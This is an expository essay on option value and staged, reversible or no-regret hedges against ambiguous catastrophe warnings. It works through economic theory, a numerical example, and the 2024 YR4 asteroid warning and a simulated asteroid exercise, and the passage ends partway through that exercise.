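# Staged, reversible and no-regret responses to ambiguous warnings of catastrophe

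## Option value, reversibility and regret in responding to a warning

An ambiguous warning of catastrophe is evidence too strong to ignore but not strong enough to establish whether the disaster will happen. Astronomers might give an asteroid a one or two per cent chance of striking the Earth, or doctors might find a new strain of influenza in a few patients. The people responsible then have three choices. They can make the full response at once, taking the costly action that would prevent or lessen the catastrophe, such as deflecting the asteroid or vaccinating the population. They can wait for better evidence. Or they can hedge, taking a smaller step now that keeps the full response possible or makes it more effective later.

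A full response to a false warning wastes everything spent on it and may cause harm. Waiting costs nothing at first, but every full response has an expiry, a date or event after which it is no longer possible or no longer works, and better evidence may arrive too late. A hedge keeps the full response open, but it costs something whether or not the threat is real, and it protects nobody until decision-makers exercise the option by going ahead with the full response. Space agencies, health ministries, air forces and AI companies have all hedged in this way. Economists have studied the underlying problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests and dams.

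### Staged, reversible and no-regret moves

"Staged", "reversible" and "no-regret" are separate properties, though the terms tend to appear together in arguments for hedging. A response can have one of these properties without the others.

A staged move splits the response into steps, each with its own decision to continue or stop. In a spacecraft design study, for example, the agency pays engineers for a year, then looks at the latest estimate of the asteroid's orbit and decides whether to build. The study is staged but not reversible, because the agency cannot recover the engineers' salaries and the drawings may have little other use if the asteroid misses. Good staged programmes include off-ramps, which are planned points where managers can stop the work or put it to another use without wasting most of what they have spent.

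A reversible move is one that decision-makers can undo with little loss if the warning proves false. Sending bombers into the air on a radar warning is reversible for as long as commanders can recall the aircraft. A no-regret move is one worth taking even if the feared event never happens. The bomber flight is not one, because it brings little benefit without an attack. Building a disease laboratory that diagnoses ordinary infections every year is a no-regret move, although its owners could not recover the cost of the building. A low-regret move is one whose loss is small if the event never happens. A modest vaccine stockpile that expires unused might qualify.

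A no-regret response is worth making at any probability of catastrophe, including zero, so advocates can defend it without a theory of options. Staged and reversible responses do need one, because the case for them depends on what decision-makers will learn and do later.

Reversibility is also hard to define. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since time runs one way. It distinguishes the everyday meaning, that restoring the earlier state is impossible or very hard, from the economists' meaning, a sunk cost that nobody can recover. For hedges, a more useful concept is flexibility, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) defines using earlier work. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given outlay, the decision-maker can reach more new positions from it. By this definition,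 an irreversible hedge can still add flexibility. For example, a vaccine factory is a sunk cost, but it makes mass vaccination possible.

### Option value

The idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, even for someone indifferent to risk, goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example is a stand of virgin redwoods that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. Logging is irreversible, but a preserved forest can still be logged later. If the authorities are unsure what the standing forest is worth and expect to find out, preserving it for now has an extra benefit that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

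Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set the argument out with two periods. Write B₁(0) for the known benefit of preserving the land in the first period. In the second period the benefit is B₂(0, θ) if the land is still wild and B₂(1, θ) if someone has developed it, where θ stands for whatever is uncertain today. A decision-maker who preserves now and expects no news must later choose on averages:

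V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

One who expects to learn θ before the second choice can pick the better use in each case:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

Option value is the difference, V̂(0) − V*(0). It is never negative, because an owner who gets news before choosing can still make the choice they would have made without it. Suppose wild land will turn out to be worth 10 or nothing with equal chance, and developed land 6 for certain. Without news, the better choice is to develop, since wild land is worth only 5 on average. With news, the owner gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8, so the ability to choose later is worth 2. If the owner develops in the first period, the news is worth nothing because it can no longer change the choice.

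Fisher and Hanemann also applied the method to a partly hypothetical case, the Mexican mountain habitat of a wild perennial relative of corn that plant breeders might use to produce a new crop. They assumed a one-in-four chance that preserving the tract would yield any benefit, and put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. The option value still came to $0.328 billion, so development was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would have developed for any positive margin.

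Environmental economists usually call this quantity quasi-option value, because they already used "option value" for a different concept that depends on people's aversion to risk. Here "option value" means the expected gain from being able to choose later, with better information, instead of now.

Option value sounds much like the value of information, which is the amount by which expected results improve when a decision-maker learns the facts before choosing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that the two are distinct, though one bounds the other. As Fisher and Hanemann explain, option value is a conditional value of information, meaning what the news is worth to someone who has kept the choice open. The unconditional value allows for the possibility that the best first move is to develop at once, in which case the news may be worth nothing. Option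 value is therefore at least as great as the unconditional value. This implies that telescopes or disease surveillance are worth little to a threatened government if the full response will no longer be possible by the time they provide an answer. Conversely, according to Graham-Tomasi, a decision-maker who expects better information has more reason to stay flexible enough to use it.

Investment theorists use a different measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in 1994. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains that quasi-option value is the gain from learning given that one has postponed acting, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from postponing given that one will learn. The Dixit-Pindyck value is zero whenever acting at once is better.

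A positive option value does not by itself determine the right decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, replying to a critic who had confused option value with the net benefit of preservation, which, unlike option value, can be negative. Arrow and Fisher had claimed only that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, which one then weighs against its costs. A government can therefore be right to respond fully to a threat now, even if it expects to learn more about it later.

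The source of new information also matters. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. In dependent learning, the action itself produces the information, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells off California, and this strengthens the case for acting now. Many hedges also produce information. A probe sent to an asteroid, for example, keeps deflection possible and measures the target. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, apply the idea to people who doubt that humans cause global warming. Either cutting or raising emissions would help to reveal the cause, but nobody could undo the increase. They conclude that even a sceptic has a reason to prefer the cut.

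Good measurements of option value are scarce. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, collects a few. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting ordinary valuations right, such as the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, found that the value they placed on a year's delay to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither case involves anything like a catastrophe, and the difference between the results is a reason to work out the value of a hedge case by case.

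### A worked example

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and the full response costs 50. The response averts 90% of the loss if it starts now, but 20% if it starts only after the threat is certain, because most of the useful time has gone. A hedge costing 5 would raise that 20% to 80%. Assume for the moment that confirmation always comes in time and that decision-makers always act on it.

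If the chance of catastrophe is 3%, never responding has an expected cost of 30. Acting now costs 50, plus a 3% chance of losing another 100, for an expected cost of 53. Waiting has an expected cost of 25.5, because if the threat is real the government pays 50 and still loses 800. Hedging costs 5 whether or not the threat is real, plus 50 for the response and 200 in losses if it is, for an expected cost of 12.5.

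| Choice | Expected cost at probability p | At p = 3% | At p = 3%, if follow-through is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 1,000p | 30 | 30 |
| Respond fully now | 50 + 100p | 53 | 53 |
| Wait for confirmation | 850p | 25.5 | 27.75 |
| Hedge, then respond on confirmation | 5 + 250p | 12.5 | 23.75 |

The hedge is the best choice when the probability is between about 0.8% and 30%. Below that range the threat is too unlikely to justify spending even 5, and above it the government should stop hedging and act. Experts seldom agree on the probability when a warning is ambiguous, but this range is wide enough that one who estimates 1% and another who estimates 25% can both support the hedge.

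That agreement depends heavily on follow-through, the chance that decision-makers act once the warning is confirmed. If follow-through is only 50%, decision-makers fail to respond to half of confirmed threats, and the range of probabilities in which hedging is best shrinks to between about 1.7% and 8.6%. The lower limit rises because the hedge is less likely to be useful. The upper limit falls further, because an immediate full response does not depend on follow-through. If follow-through drops below roughly 15%, the hedge is not the best choice at any probability.

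A general formula for the net value of a hedge, compared with waiting, is:

**net value = p × r × q × Δe × L − h**

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, r is the chance that decisive information arrives before expiry, and q is follow-through. Δe is the extra share of the loss that the later response averts because of the hedge (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the example), L is the loss, and h is the cost of the hedge. When p is 3% and r and q are both 1, the formula gives 0.03 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 5 = 13, which is the gap between 25.5 and 12.5 in the table. The cost of the full response drops out because the government pays it on confirmation whether or not it hedged. This holds only if a late response is worth making without the hedge, as it is here, since it costs 50 and reduces the loss by 200.

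Because the terms multiply, a few moderate weaknesses can remove most of the hedge's value. If decisive information has an even chance of arriving in time, and decision-makers have an even chance of acting on it, the hedge keeps a quarter of its gross value. When the threat has a 3% probability, that quarter is worth 4.5, less than the hedge's cost of 5.

The same example shows how a hedge raises the value of information. At a probability of 3%, a government that had hedged and then learned nothing more would do best not to carry out the full response, at an expected total cost of 35. Timely confirmation lowers that cost to 12.5, so the information is worth 22.5. The same information is worth only 4.5 to a government that had just waited, because it lowers the expected cost from 30 to 25.5. The difference of 18 is the value of the hedge before subtracting its cost.

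The formula omits several things, including false confirmation. A government that already has the means to respond may be quicker to use them on bad evidence. If having the hedge raised the chance of a needless full response by ten percentage points, the expected cost would rise by 4.85 (0.97 × 0.10 × 50), nearly doubling the price of the hedge.

Another omission is harm done by the hedge itself. An armed bomber on alert can crash, for example, and such damage belongs in h even though it never appears in a budget.

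The formula also treats p as fixed, which is a safe assumption for asteroids but not for people, who may react to the hedge. An adversary may read bombers taking off as the start of an attack. An AI company that makes an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if its system shows a stated capability, may feel freer to press on until then, or may persuade its rivals to be more careful. In the example, a hedge that raised the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 4% would add 2.5 to expected losses, which is half the hedge's original price. A hedge that lowered the chance would similarly reduce expected losses.

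### Protection is irreversible too

The main theoretical objection to all this is that protecting against a catastrophe usually means building or buying something, and the money is gone if the threat proves false. Leaving the redwoods alone, by contrast, preserves the option without any investment. Sunstein writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". He cites Judge Richard Posner's argument that modest cuts in greenhouse gases buy an option to slow warming more cheaply later, but answers that the capital costs of those cuts are also sunk. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same tension. The prospect of learning is a reason to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, but also a reason to hold back on pollution-control equipment that may turn out to be a waste.

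Neither pull is always stronger. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds for all-or-nothing choices, or where benefits rise in proportion to the scale of the action. In 1980 Larry Epstein worked out conditions for the wider case, in which a decision-maker can do a little more or a little less. Roughly, the answer depends on how the benefit of one more unit of early action varies with later beliefs. Better information calls for less early action if that relationship curves one way, and more if it curves the other way. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses one of his examples, a firm that must install machinery before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning leads the firm to install less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they cannot.

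Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, then showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so economists could not use his analysis to tell whether the prospect of learning more justifies larger or smaller emissions cuts now. Using a numerical climate model, they found that for most parameter values countries should cut emissions less now if they expect better information about damages. Narain and colleagues reply that a problem can fail conditions of this kind and still show the irreversibility effect, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They regard the two genuine exceptions they examine as special and probably unimportant in practice. Two of them, Hanemann and Fisher, had helped to build the theory they were defending, but the logical point is sound, and it means that the direction of the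 effect has to be calculated for each case.

The worked example shows both effects. If no further news could arrive, the best policy would be to do nothing below a probability of about 5.6% and to respond fully above it. If the government expects to learn more, the hedge is the best policy between 0.8% and 30%. The hedge is more than the government would otherwise do below 5.6% and less than it would otherwise do above, so a critic is right to say that expected learning can favour spending less on protection today.

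Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, tried to measure the balance. In his model, policymakers either cut carbon dioxide emissions sharply over the next two decades or stay close to business as usual. In 2020, once the uncertainty about damages is resolved, they choose between a strict ceiling on atmospheric concentrations (450 parts per million) and a looser one (550). He defined the option value of early cuts as the value of future information under early cuts minus its value under business as usual, the same subtraction that gave 18 above.

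In his central case, damages had a 10% chance of being 7.8 times higher than otherwise. When the analysis ignored learning, early cuts cost more than delay by 0.51% of gross world product in 1990. Allowing for learning reduced the difference to 0.26%. The option value was therefore about half the apparent extra cost, or some $50 billion. It was positive in six of the ten cases he ran. In the other four, early cuts were already cheaper than delay, and the prospect of learning reduced their cost advantage.

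This only partly answers the objection. It shows that environmental irreversibility can outweigh sunk investment by a sizeable amount, but option value never reversed the choice between the two policies in any of the ten cases. Ha-Duong attributes this to having given his model only two policies to choose from. Earlier studies that he reviews also disagreed with each other. William Nordhaus found that uncertainty raised the best rate of emission control by about half, while Kolstad found that sunk investment mattered more than irreversible climate change, except where the effects were catastrophic. Ha-Duong's least encouraging case is the one most like a faint warning. When he lowered the chance of high damages to 2%, option value fell to 3% of the extra cost of early cuts. However, his high damages were several times the low ones, whereas a catastrophe might be hundreds of times worse than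 a false alarm, and in the formula above a larger L makes up for a smaller p.

The speed at which an economy can change course had a clearer effect. Ha-Duong's central case gave the energy system a characteristic time of 50 years. With a faster system of 20 years, the option value of early cuts was negative, at −0.30% of gross world product. With a slower system of 200 years, the option value rose to 0.63%, because a late start made the strict ceiling much more expensive to reach.

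## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the decision to wait for more observations

A survey telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. It was growing fainter as it moved away. Its orbit brings it back roughly every four years, in 2028 and 2032, and the first calculations showed a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

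That chance passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and orbit modellers that the United Nations recommended setting up, issued its first formal warning. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) calculates that an asteroid of this size with a 1% chance of striking should turn up about once in 50 years, since asteroids of this size strike about once in 5,000 years.

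The estimated impact probability reached 3.1% on 18 February. It had fallen below 1% by 21 February and to 0.004% by 23 February. The next day, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear for Earth.

### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Astronomers fit an orbit to measurements of an asteroid's position in the sky. Small errors in those measurements grow when astronomers project the orbit eight years ahead, so the forecast is a long, thin region of possible positions. The impact probability is the share of that region that the Earth covers, weighted by how likely each position is.

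Suppose the region is a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth takes up about 16,000 kilometres of it, including the extra width that its gravity adds, so the chance of impact is 1.6%. New observations halve the line. If the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 3.2%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. When the line shrinks to 200,000 kilometres, the chance rises to 8% if the Earth is still on it and drops to zero if not.

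An asteroid that is going to miss can therefore look increasingly dangerous for weeks before it looks safe. The rise to 3.1% was real evidence of a possible impact, since many harmless asteroids are ruled out earlier, but about 97 in 100 such cases would still end in a miss. IAWN had written in its January warning that by April the probability might reach a couple of tens of per cent, but would more likely fall back below 1%.

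### What the advisory group decided

The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), whose members are national space agencies, is responsible for recommending space missions. It considers a threat when the chance of impact exceeds 1% and the object is larger than 50 metres. SMPAG met on 31 January 2025 and concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action". By 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6%, it had begun to discuss activities but still thought it premature to develop specific mission recommendations. It planned to monitor the asteroid and reconsider around the end of April, shortly before telescopes were expected to lose sight of it, or sooner if the threat grew. SMPAG could not have ordered a mission, because it has no decision-making authority, as Boley and Byers (2021) point out in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*.

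At IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), on 4 February, members agreed to issue another notice if the chance of impact rose above 10% (the agreed level for planning on the ground), fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to observe. Their orbit specialists expected the chance to fall below 0.1%, but thought a significant chance of impact might remain. IAWN asked astronomers to start requesting time on the largest telescopes "just in case", and to search their archives for images from 2016, when the asteroid had previously passed. These small precautions made decisive information more likely to arrive in time.

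Waiting until April gave up very little. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) later calculated in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* that even a probe ready on the ground could not have launched before December 2025 or reached the asteroid before January 2027. No such probe existed, and interplanetary spacecraft usually take three to five years to build, so a three-month delay in starting one would have taken up a small part of the schedule.

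### The remaining threat to the Moon

After observations ruled out an impact with the Earth, an impact with the Moon was still possible. The James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's diameter as about 60 metres in March 2025 and its position for the last time in May. By then the estimated chance of a lunar impact in December 2032 was 4.3%, higher than the estimate for an Earth impact had ever been. Ground-based telescopes would not be able to observe the asteroid again until June 2028.

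An impact on the Moon would have been much less serious than one on Earth. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the collision would have released energy equal to about 6.5 million tons of TNT and dug a crater a kilometre wide. The main worry was the debris. Barbee and colleagues cite modelling in which the number of small meteoroids in low Earth orbit could rise to as much as 1,000 times normal for a few days, possibly endangering astronauts and satellites.

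### A calendar of spacecraft options

Writing in August 2025, Barbee and colleagues, most of them at NASA centres and American national laboratories, worked out which spacecraft could still reach the asteroid and when each would have to leave. A flyby probe passes the asteroid at speed and observes it only briefly, while a rendezvous probe matches its speed and stays alongside. Deflection nudges the asteroid onto a new path without breaking it up. Disruption blasts it into small, widely scattered fragments with a fast-moving spacecraft (a kinetic impactor) or a nuclear explosive.

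| Option | Last dates to divert or launch | Arrival | Main cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert Psyche | June or July 2026 | Flyby in January 2029 or rendezvous in December 2030 | Gives up its own mission |
| Divert OSIRIS-APEX | September 2026 to June 2027 | Flyby in October or November 2028 | Gives up its rendezvous with the asteroid Apophis |
| Launch Janus from storage | June or December 2028 | October 2028 or February 2029 | Needs reassembly, and its camera may not be good enough |
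| Kinetic deflection | July 2028 | Around November 2028 | No time to measure the asteroid's mass first |
| Nuclear deflection | October to December 2028 | 2029 to 2031 | Three years to build a craft that normally takes at least five |
| New flyby probe | December 2028 | June 2029 | Work must start in late 2025 |
| New rendezvous probe | November 2029 | June 2032 | Arrives only six months before the possible impact |
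| Nuclear disruption | December 2029 to October 2031 | June to September 2032 | Sends a one-megaton explosive into space |
| Kinetic disruption | April 2030 to April 2032 | January to September 2032 | Needs a heavy craft and precise aim |

Diverting a spacecraft already in flight avoids years of construction but can sacrifice its original mission. OSIRIS-APEX, which brought back samples of the asteroid Bennu in 2023, is due to meet Apophis in 2029. Changing its speed by one metre per second on 8 June 2027 would send it past 2024 YR4 instead, but it could then no longer visit Apophis. If controllers diverted it in September 2026, it could fly past both asteroids, but this would use about 510 of the roughly 525 metres per second of manoeuvring capacity it had left. Waiting to decide could give controllers more information but would preserve less of the original mission.

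The Psyche spacecraft, on its way to the asteroid of the same name, had the earliest deadlines and might not have had enough propellant for the rendezvous option. *Feasibility Analysis of a Hypothetical Kinetic-impact Deflection of 2024 YR4* (Nakagawa, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Japan's Hayabusa2 probe could also have been diverted, to crash into 2024 YR4 and protect the Earth.

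Janus, a pair of small spacecraft, had no mission to give up because it had missed its launch when Psyche, with which it was sharing a rocket, fell behind schedule. Engineers had partly dismantled the two spacecraft and put them into storage. Janus was designed to pass asteroids about a kilometre wide at 3 to 3.5 kilometres per second. The June 2028 launch would take it past a 60-metre object at about 10 kilometres per second, and nobody had worked out whether it could observe the object well enough to be useful.

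All the diversion dates fall before June 2028, when ground-based telescopes could next observe the asteroid. The first Janus launch window is also that month, and a new flyby probe would have to be nearly finished by then. Without another observation from space, agencies would have had to choose among these options with the probability still at 4.3%.

### Why deflection was impractical

A push meant to deflect an asteroid must be strong enough to make it miss but not so strong that it breaks up. Barbee and colleagues used a rule of thumb that the change in speed should not exceed a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed at which loose material on its surface escapes its gravity. For a typical estimate of 2024 YR4's mass, the limit is about a third of a centimetre per second.

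Whether such a gentle push would be enough depended on its timing. In November 2028, when the asteroid would be closest to the Sun, changing its velocity by 0.22 centimetres per second would have moved it across the full width of the lunar target. Fifty days before impact, the same shift would have required a change of 310 centimetres per second, hundreds of times the safe limit. A kinetic impactor had to launch by July 2028 to strike near the best moment.

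The other difficulty was the asteroid's mass, which could have been anything from about 50 million to 700 million kilograms. At the heavy end, a single 72-kilogram impactor could have moved the asteroid most of the way across the target. At the light end, even a two-kilogram impactor would have reached the safe limit after moving it only about 30% of the way. Without knowing the mass, engineers could not design one spacecraft for both cases. A reconnaissance probe might have narrowed the range, but there was no time to build one, fly it and use its results before July 2028. Deflection was in effect no longer an option by the time Barbee and colleagues assessed it, three years before the last launch date.

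Disruption left more room for error than deflection, because too much force does no harm. A kinetic impactor on the best trajectories could shatter an asteroid up to about 81 metres across, which covers nearly the whole range of possible sizes, so disruption depended less on what a probe might find. It also remained an option for years longer, though the paper recommended doing it at least three months before the encounter so that the fragments could spread out.

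### Starting in 2025 or waiting for Webb

Barbee and colleagues combine these pieces into three example campaigns. The first uses a flyby probe and a kinetic disruption craft, and work on both had to begin in the last quarter of 2025. The probe needed three years of development before its December 2028 launch. The disruption craft needed about four and a half years before its April 2030 launch, with the final year left open for changes based on the probe's findings. The second campaign adds a rendezvous probe, which would observe the disruption and track the debris.

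The third option leaves out the flyby and replaces the kinetic impactor with a nuclear explosive. Its rendezvous probe would launch in November 2029 and the craft carrying the explosive in December 2030, with a backup launch in October 2031. Since no spacecraft had to launch in 2028, agencies could wait to decide whether to start building until Webb had tried to observe the asteroid again in early 2026.

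That delay gave up the early flyby and a comfortable schedule, but it did not commit anyone to using a nuclear weapon. By the paper's dates, a kinetic craft begun in March 2026 would miss the April 2030 launch. That would leave six years to prepare for the April 2032 launch, with no backup launch afterward.

They also suggested that agencies could avoid choosing between starting early and waiting by beginning development before June 2028 under a conditional plan, with off-ramps in case later observations ruled out an impact. The idea is sensible, and the Webb observation would have been a natural first off-ramp because it came only months after the start date for the first two campaigns. But they did not design such a plan or estimate its cost, so it is hard to know how much money an agency would have lost by starting in late 2025 and stopping in March 2026.

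### Would a probe be worth sending anyway?

Barbee and colleagues argue that a reconnaissance probe would be useful even if the asteroid missed the Moon, which is a no-regret argument. They cite the ten-year plan for planetary science that the US National Academies published in 2022. The plan recommends that the next planetary defence demonstration, after two missions already chosen, be a rapid flyby of an asteroid roughly 50 to 100 metres across. Hibberd (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*, relied on the same recommendation when the chance of an Earth impact had fallen to 0.36%.

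The recommendation gives a probe some value even if the asteroid poses no threat, but any difficult target of about the same size would satisfy it. It therefore supports a demonstration mission at some point, and gives little reason to start one in late 2025 just to reach 2024 YR4.

The proposed mission is also an odd example of a rapid response. Barbee and colleagues say a rapid-response system should be able to launch within a few months of an asteroid's discovery, but their suggested November 2029 launch would come almost five years after 2024 YR4 was discovered. The mission could test how well a spacecraft finds and photographs a small, fast-moving target, but it would do less to show that an agency could launch quickly.

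The argument is weaker still for Psyche and OSIRIS-APEX, because diverting either one would mean losing a mission that scientists already wanted. A purpose-built probe is better described as a low-regret move, and becomes a no-regret one only if the agency would have paid for a demonstration anyway and has no better target for it. The agencies do not seem to have been persuaded. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), which covers 8 and 9 October, records a review of the lessons from the first warning and plans for a working group on missions to Apophis. It records no decision on a mission to 2024 YR4, although the first two campaigns had to begin that quarter.

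### The Webb observations of February 2026

According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, most people assumed the asteroid would stay out of sight until 2028. A team of astronomers then found two short periods, on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it would pass in front of enough well-mapped stars for Webb to measure its position. In July 2025, Rivkin, de Wit and colleagues requested about five hours of exposure in each period in their telescope proposal, *Enabling early decision making for a possible lunar impact in 2032* (2025). They hoped to cut the uncertainty about tenfold, and gave an 80% chance that the probability of a lunar impact would fall below 1% and a 5% chance that it would rise above 30%.

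The request was modest, but observing in both periods meant using time Webb could have spent on other astronomy and pointing the telescope in the direction where micrometeoroids are most likely to damage it.

Barbee and colleagues expected a successful detection to change the probability of a lunar impact considerably but not to settle whether one would happen, yet the detection ruled it out. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) found in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. NASA announced the result on 5 March and stressed that the orbit had not changed.

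The calculation works like the earlier one for the Earth. Along the line of possible positions, the range that would lead to an impact with the Moon is about 2,630 kilometres wide. Before February, the estimate had a standard error of 23,000 kilometres and was centred about 10,000 kilometres from the middle of that range. A bell curve with those values gives about a 4% chance of impact. The new data cut the standard error by a factor of 32, to 720 kilometres, and moved the centre of the estimate further away, to about 20,000 kilometres, or 28 standard errors, from the nearest edge of the range.

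The unexpected precision made little difference. With the same central estimate and only the planned tenfold improvement, the Moon would still have been more than eight standard errors away. The extra precision would have mattered far more if the asteroid had been heading straight for the Moon. An error of 2,300 kilometres would then have put the impact probability at about 43%, while an error of 720 kilometres would have put it at about 93%, enough to justify starting on a disruption mission.

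### Was waiting right, or lucky?

Waiting was the right response to the Earth threat, given what people knew at the time. More observations were certain to arrive within weeks, specialists expected them to rule out an impact, and no spacecraft could have launched before December of that year. Starting to build one in February rather than May would have improved a later response very little.

The case for waiting on the lunar threat is also good. In October 2025, decision-makers had a strong prospect of a clear answer within five months, provided that Webb could find the asteroid. That answer would come before June 2026, the first date for diverting a spacecraft, and well before the disruption launches. The possible harm was mostly to satellites, and it was not certain that governments would act on a confirmed threat. In Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the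 moon after all*, Kathryn Kumamoto, who leads planetary defence work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said there was "a reasonable chance" of an attempt to stop the asteroid if the danger to space hardware proved substantial.

One reason to credit luck is that so much depended on a single telescope. Webb was the only observatory that could see the asteroid before 2028, it had two usable periods, and the target was about four billion times too faint for the human eye. The team developed new techniques to measure so faint an object against much brighter stars, according to an interview with the two astronomers who led the work (NASA, 2026). In some of the first night's images, they could use only two stars to fix the asteroid's position. If the attempt had failed, every diversion option would have expired while the probability stood at 4.3%, and the June 2028 observations would have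 come about a month before the last launch date for kinetic deflection.

Astronomers were able to rule out an Earth impact partly because the asteroid was large enough to remain visible. De Wit and colleagues consider a 10-metre object on the same orbit. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes in early February 2025, when its chance of hitting the Earth was still above 1%. Such an object would do much less damage and would fall below SMPAG's size threshold, but the example shows that waiting does not always allow more observations.

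Older images may have offered a second way to answer the question. IAWN had urged observatories to search their past images for the asteroid. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, searched images that a survey at Palomar Observatory in California took in 2016 and found what appear to be earlier sightings. These imply that the asteroid will pass about 22,000 kilometres from the Moon's centre, in good agreement with Webb. They put the chance of such a match arising from noise at about five in a billion. But they completed the search more than a year after the warning, and they described the sightings as candidates still to be confirmed, so a space agency might have hesitated to cancel a mission on that evidence alone.

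The outcome is poor evidence for either reading, because a 4.3% chance of impact meant inaction had about a 96% chance of looking wise afterwards. A better test is whether anyone compared the cost of a few months' early design work with the options it would have preserved. Barbee and colleagues gave the dates needed for this comparison, but not the budgets. If no agency made one, the decision to wait was sounder than the process behind it, because the chance to start in 2025 lapsed by default.

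## Reconnaissance before deflection in simulated asteroid threats

No space agency had to decide whether to build anything in response to asteroid 2024 YR4, but agencies have practised that decision on invented asteroids. In these exercises, specialists work out a realistic orbit, release information in instalments and ask participants what they would do. This section's main example is 2024 PDC25, an imaginary asteroid that SMPAG's members worked on from August 2024 to prepare for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference. Cano, Barbee and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios*.

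The first part ran in real time. On 1 August 2024 a mock warning gave the asteroid a 1.6% chance of hitting Earth on 24 April 2041. It was probably 90 to 160 metres across, but could have been anywhere from 50 to 280. By early October the chance had reached 10%. If the asteroid was on course to hit Earth, telescope observations would raise the probability to 40% by the end of the year and 100% by August 2025.

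### Paying for design before construction

Space agencies divide a mission into lettered phases. In phases A and B, engineers work out whether the mission is feasible and produce a preliminary design. In phases C and D, they finish the design, then build and test the spacecraft. Agencies spend most of the money in phases C and D, when they buy hardware.

At 10%, SMPAG recommended starting phases A and B as soon as possible for a flyby probe, a rendezvous probe and two kinds of deflection craft: kinetic impactors and spacecraft that push an asteroid with an ion beam. It also suggested looking for a spacecraft already in flight that could visit the asteroid. It did not recommend building anything yet.

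Design is the cheapest step that brings a launch closer. Further telescope observations cost less but do not shorten the time needed to build a spacecraft. Cano and colleagues assume that a flyby probe takes at least three years to prepare, including one year of design, and a rendezvous probe at least five, including two of design. An agency can therefore complete a third or more of the schedule before the large costs begin. If the flyby probe's design year began in October 2024, it would end two months after telescopes had shown whether the asteroid would hit, so the agency would not have to order hardware for a false alarm.

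The paper gives no budget for the design phases, so the following calculation is rough. In a similar exercise, NASA estimated that a flyby mission would cost $200 million to $400 million. Suppose the mission costs $300 million and design accounts for a tenth of that. An agency that starts designing at a 10% chance of impact has a 90% chance of writing off $30 million, an expected waste of $27 million. If it committed irrevocably to the whole mission, the expected waste would be $270 million.

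### What the flyby found

The second part of the exercise jumped to April 2028. In the scenario, governments had approved construction of the flyby probe once impact was certain. The probe had launched in September 2027 and passed the asteroid on 12 April 2028.

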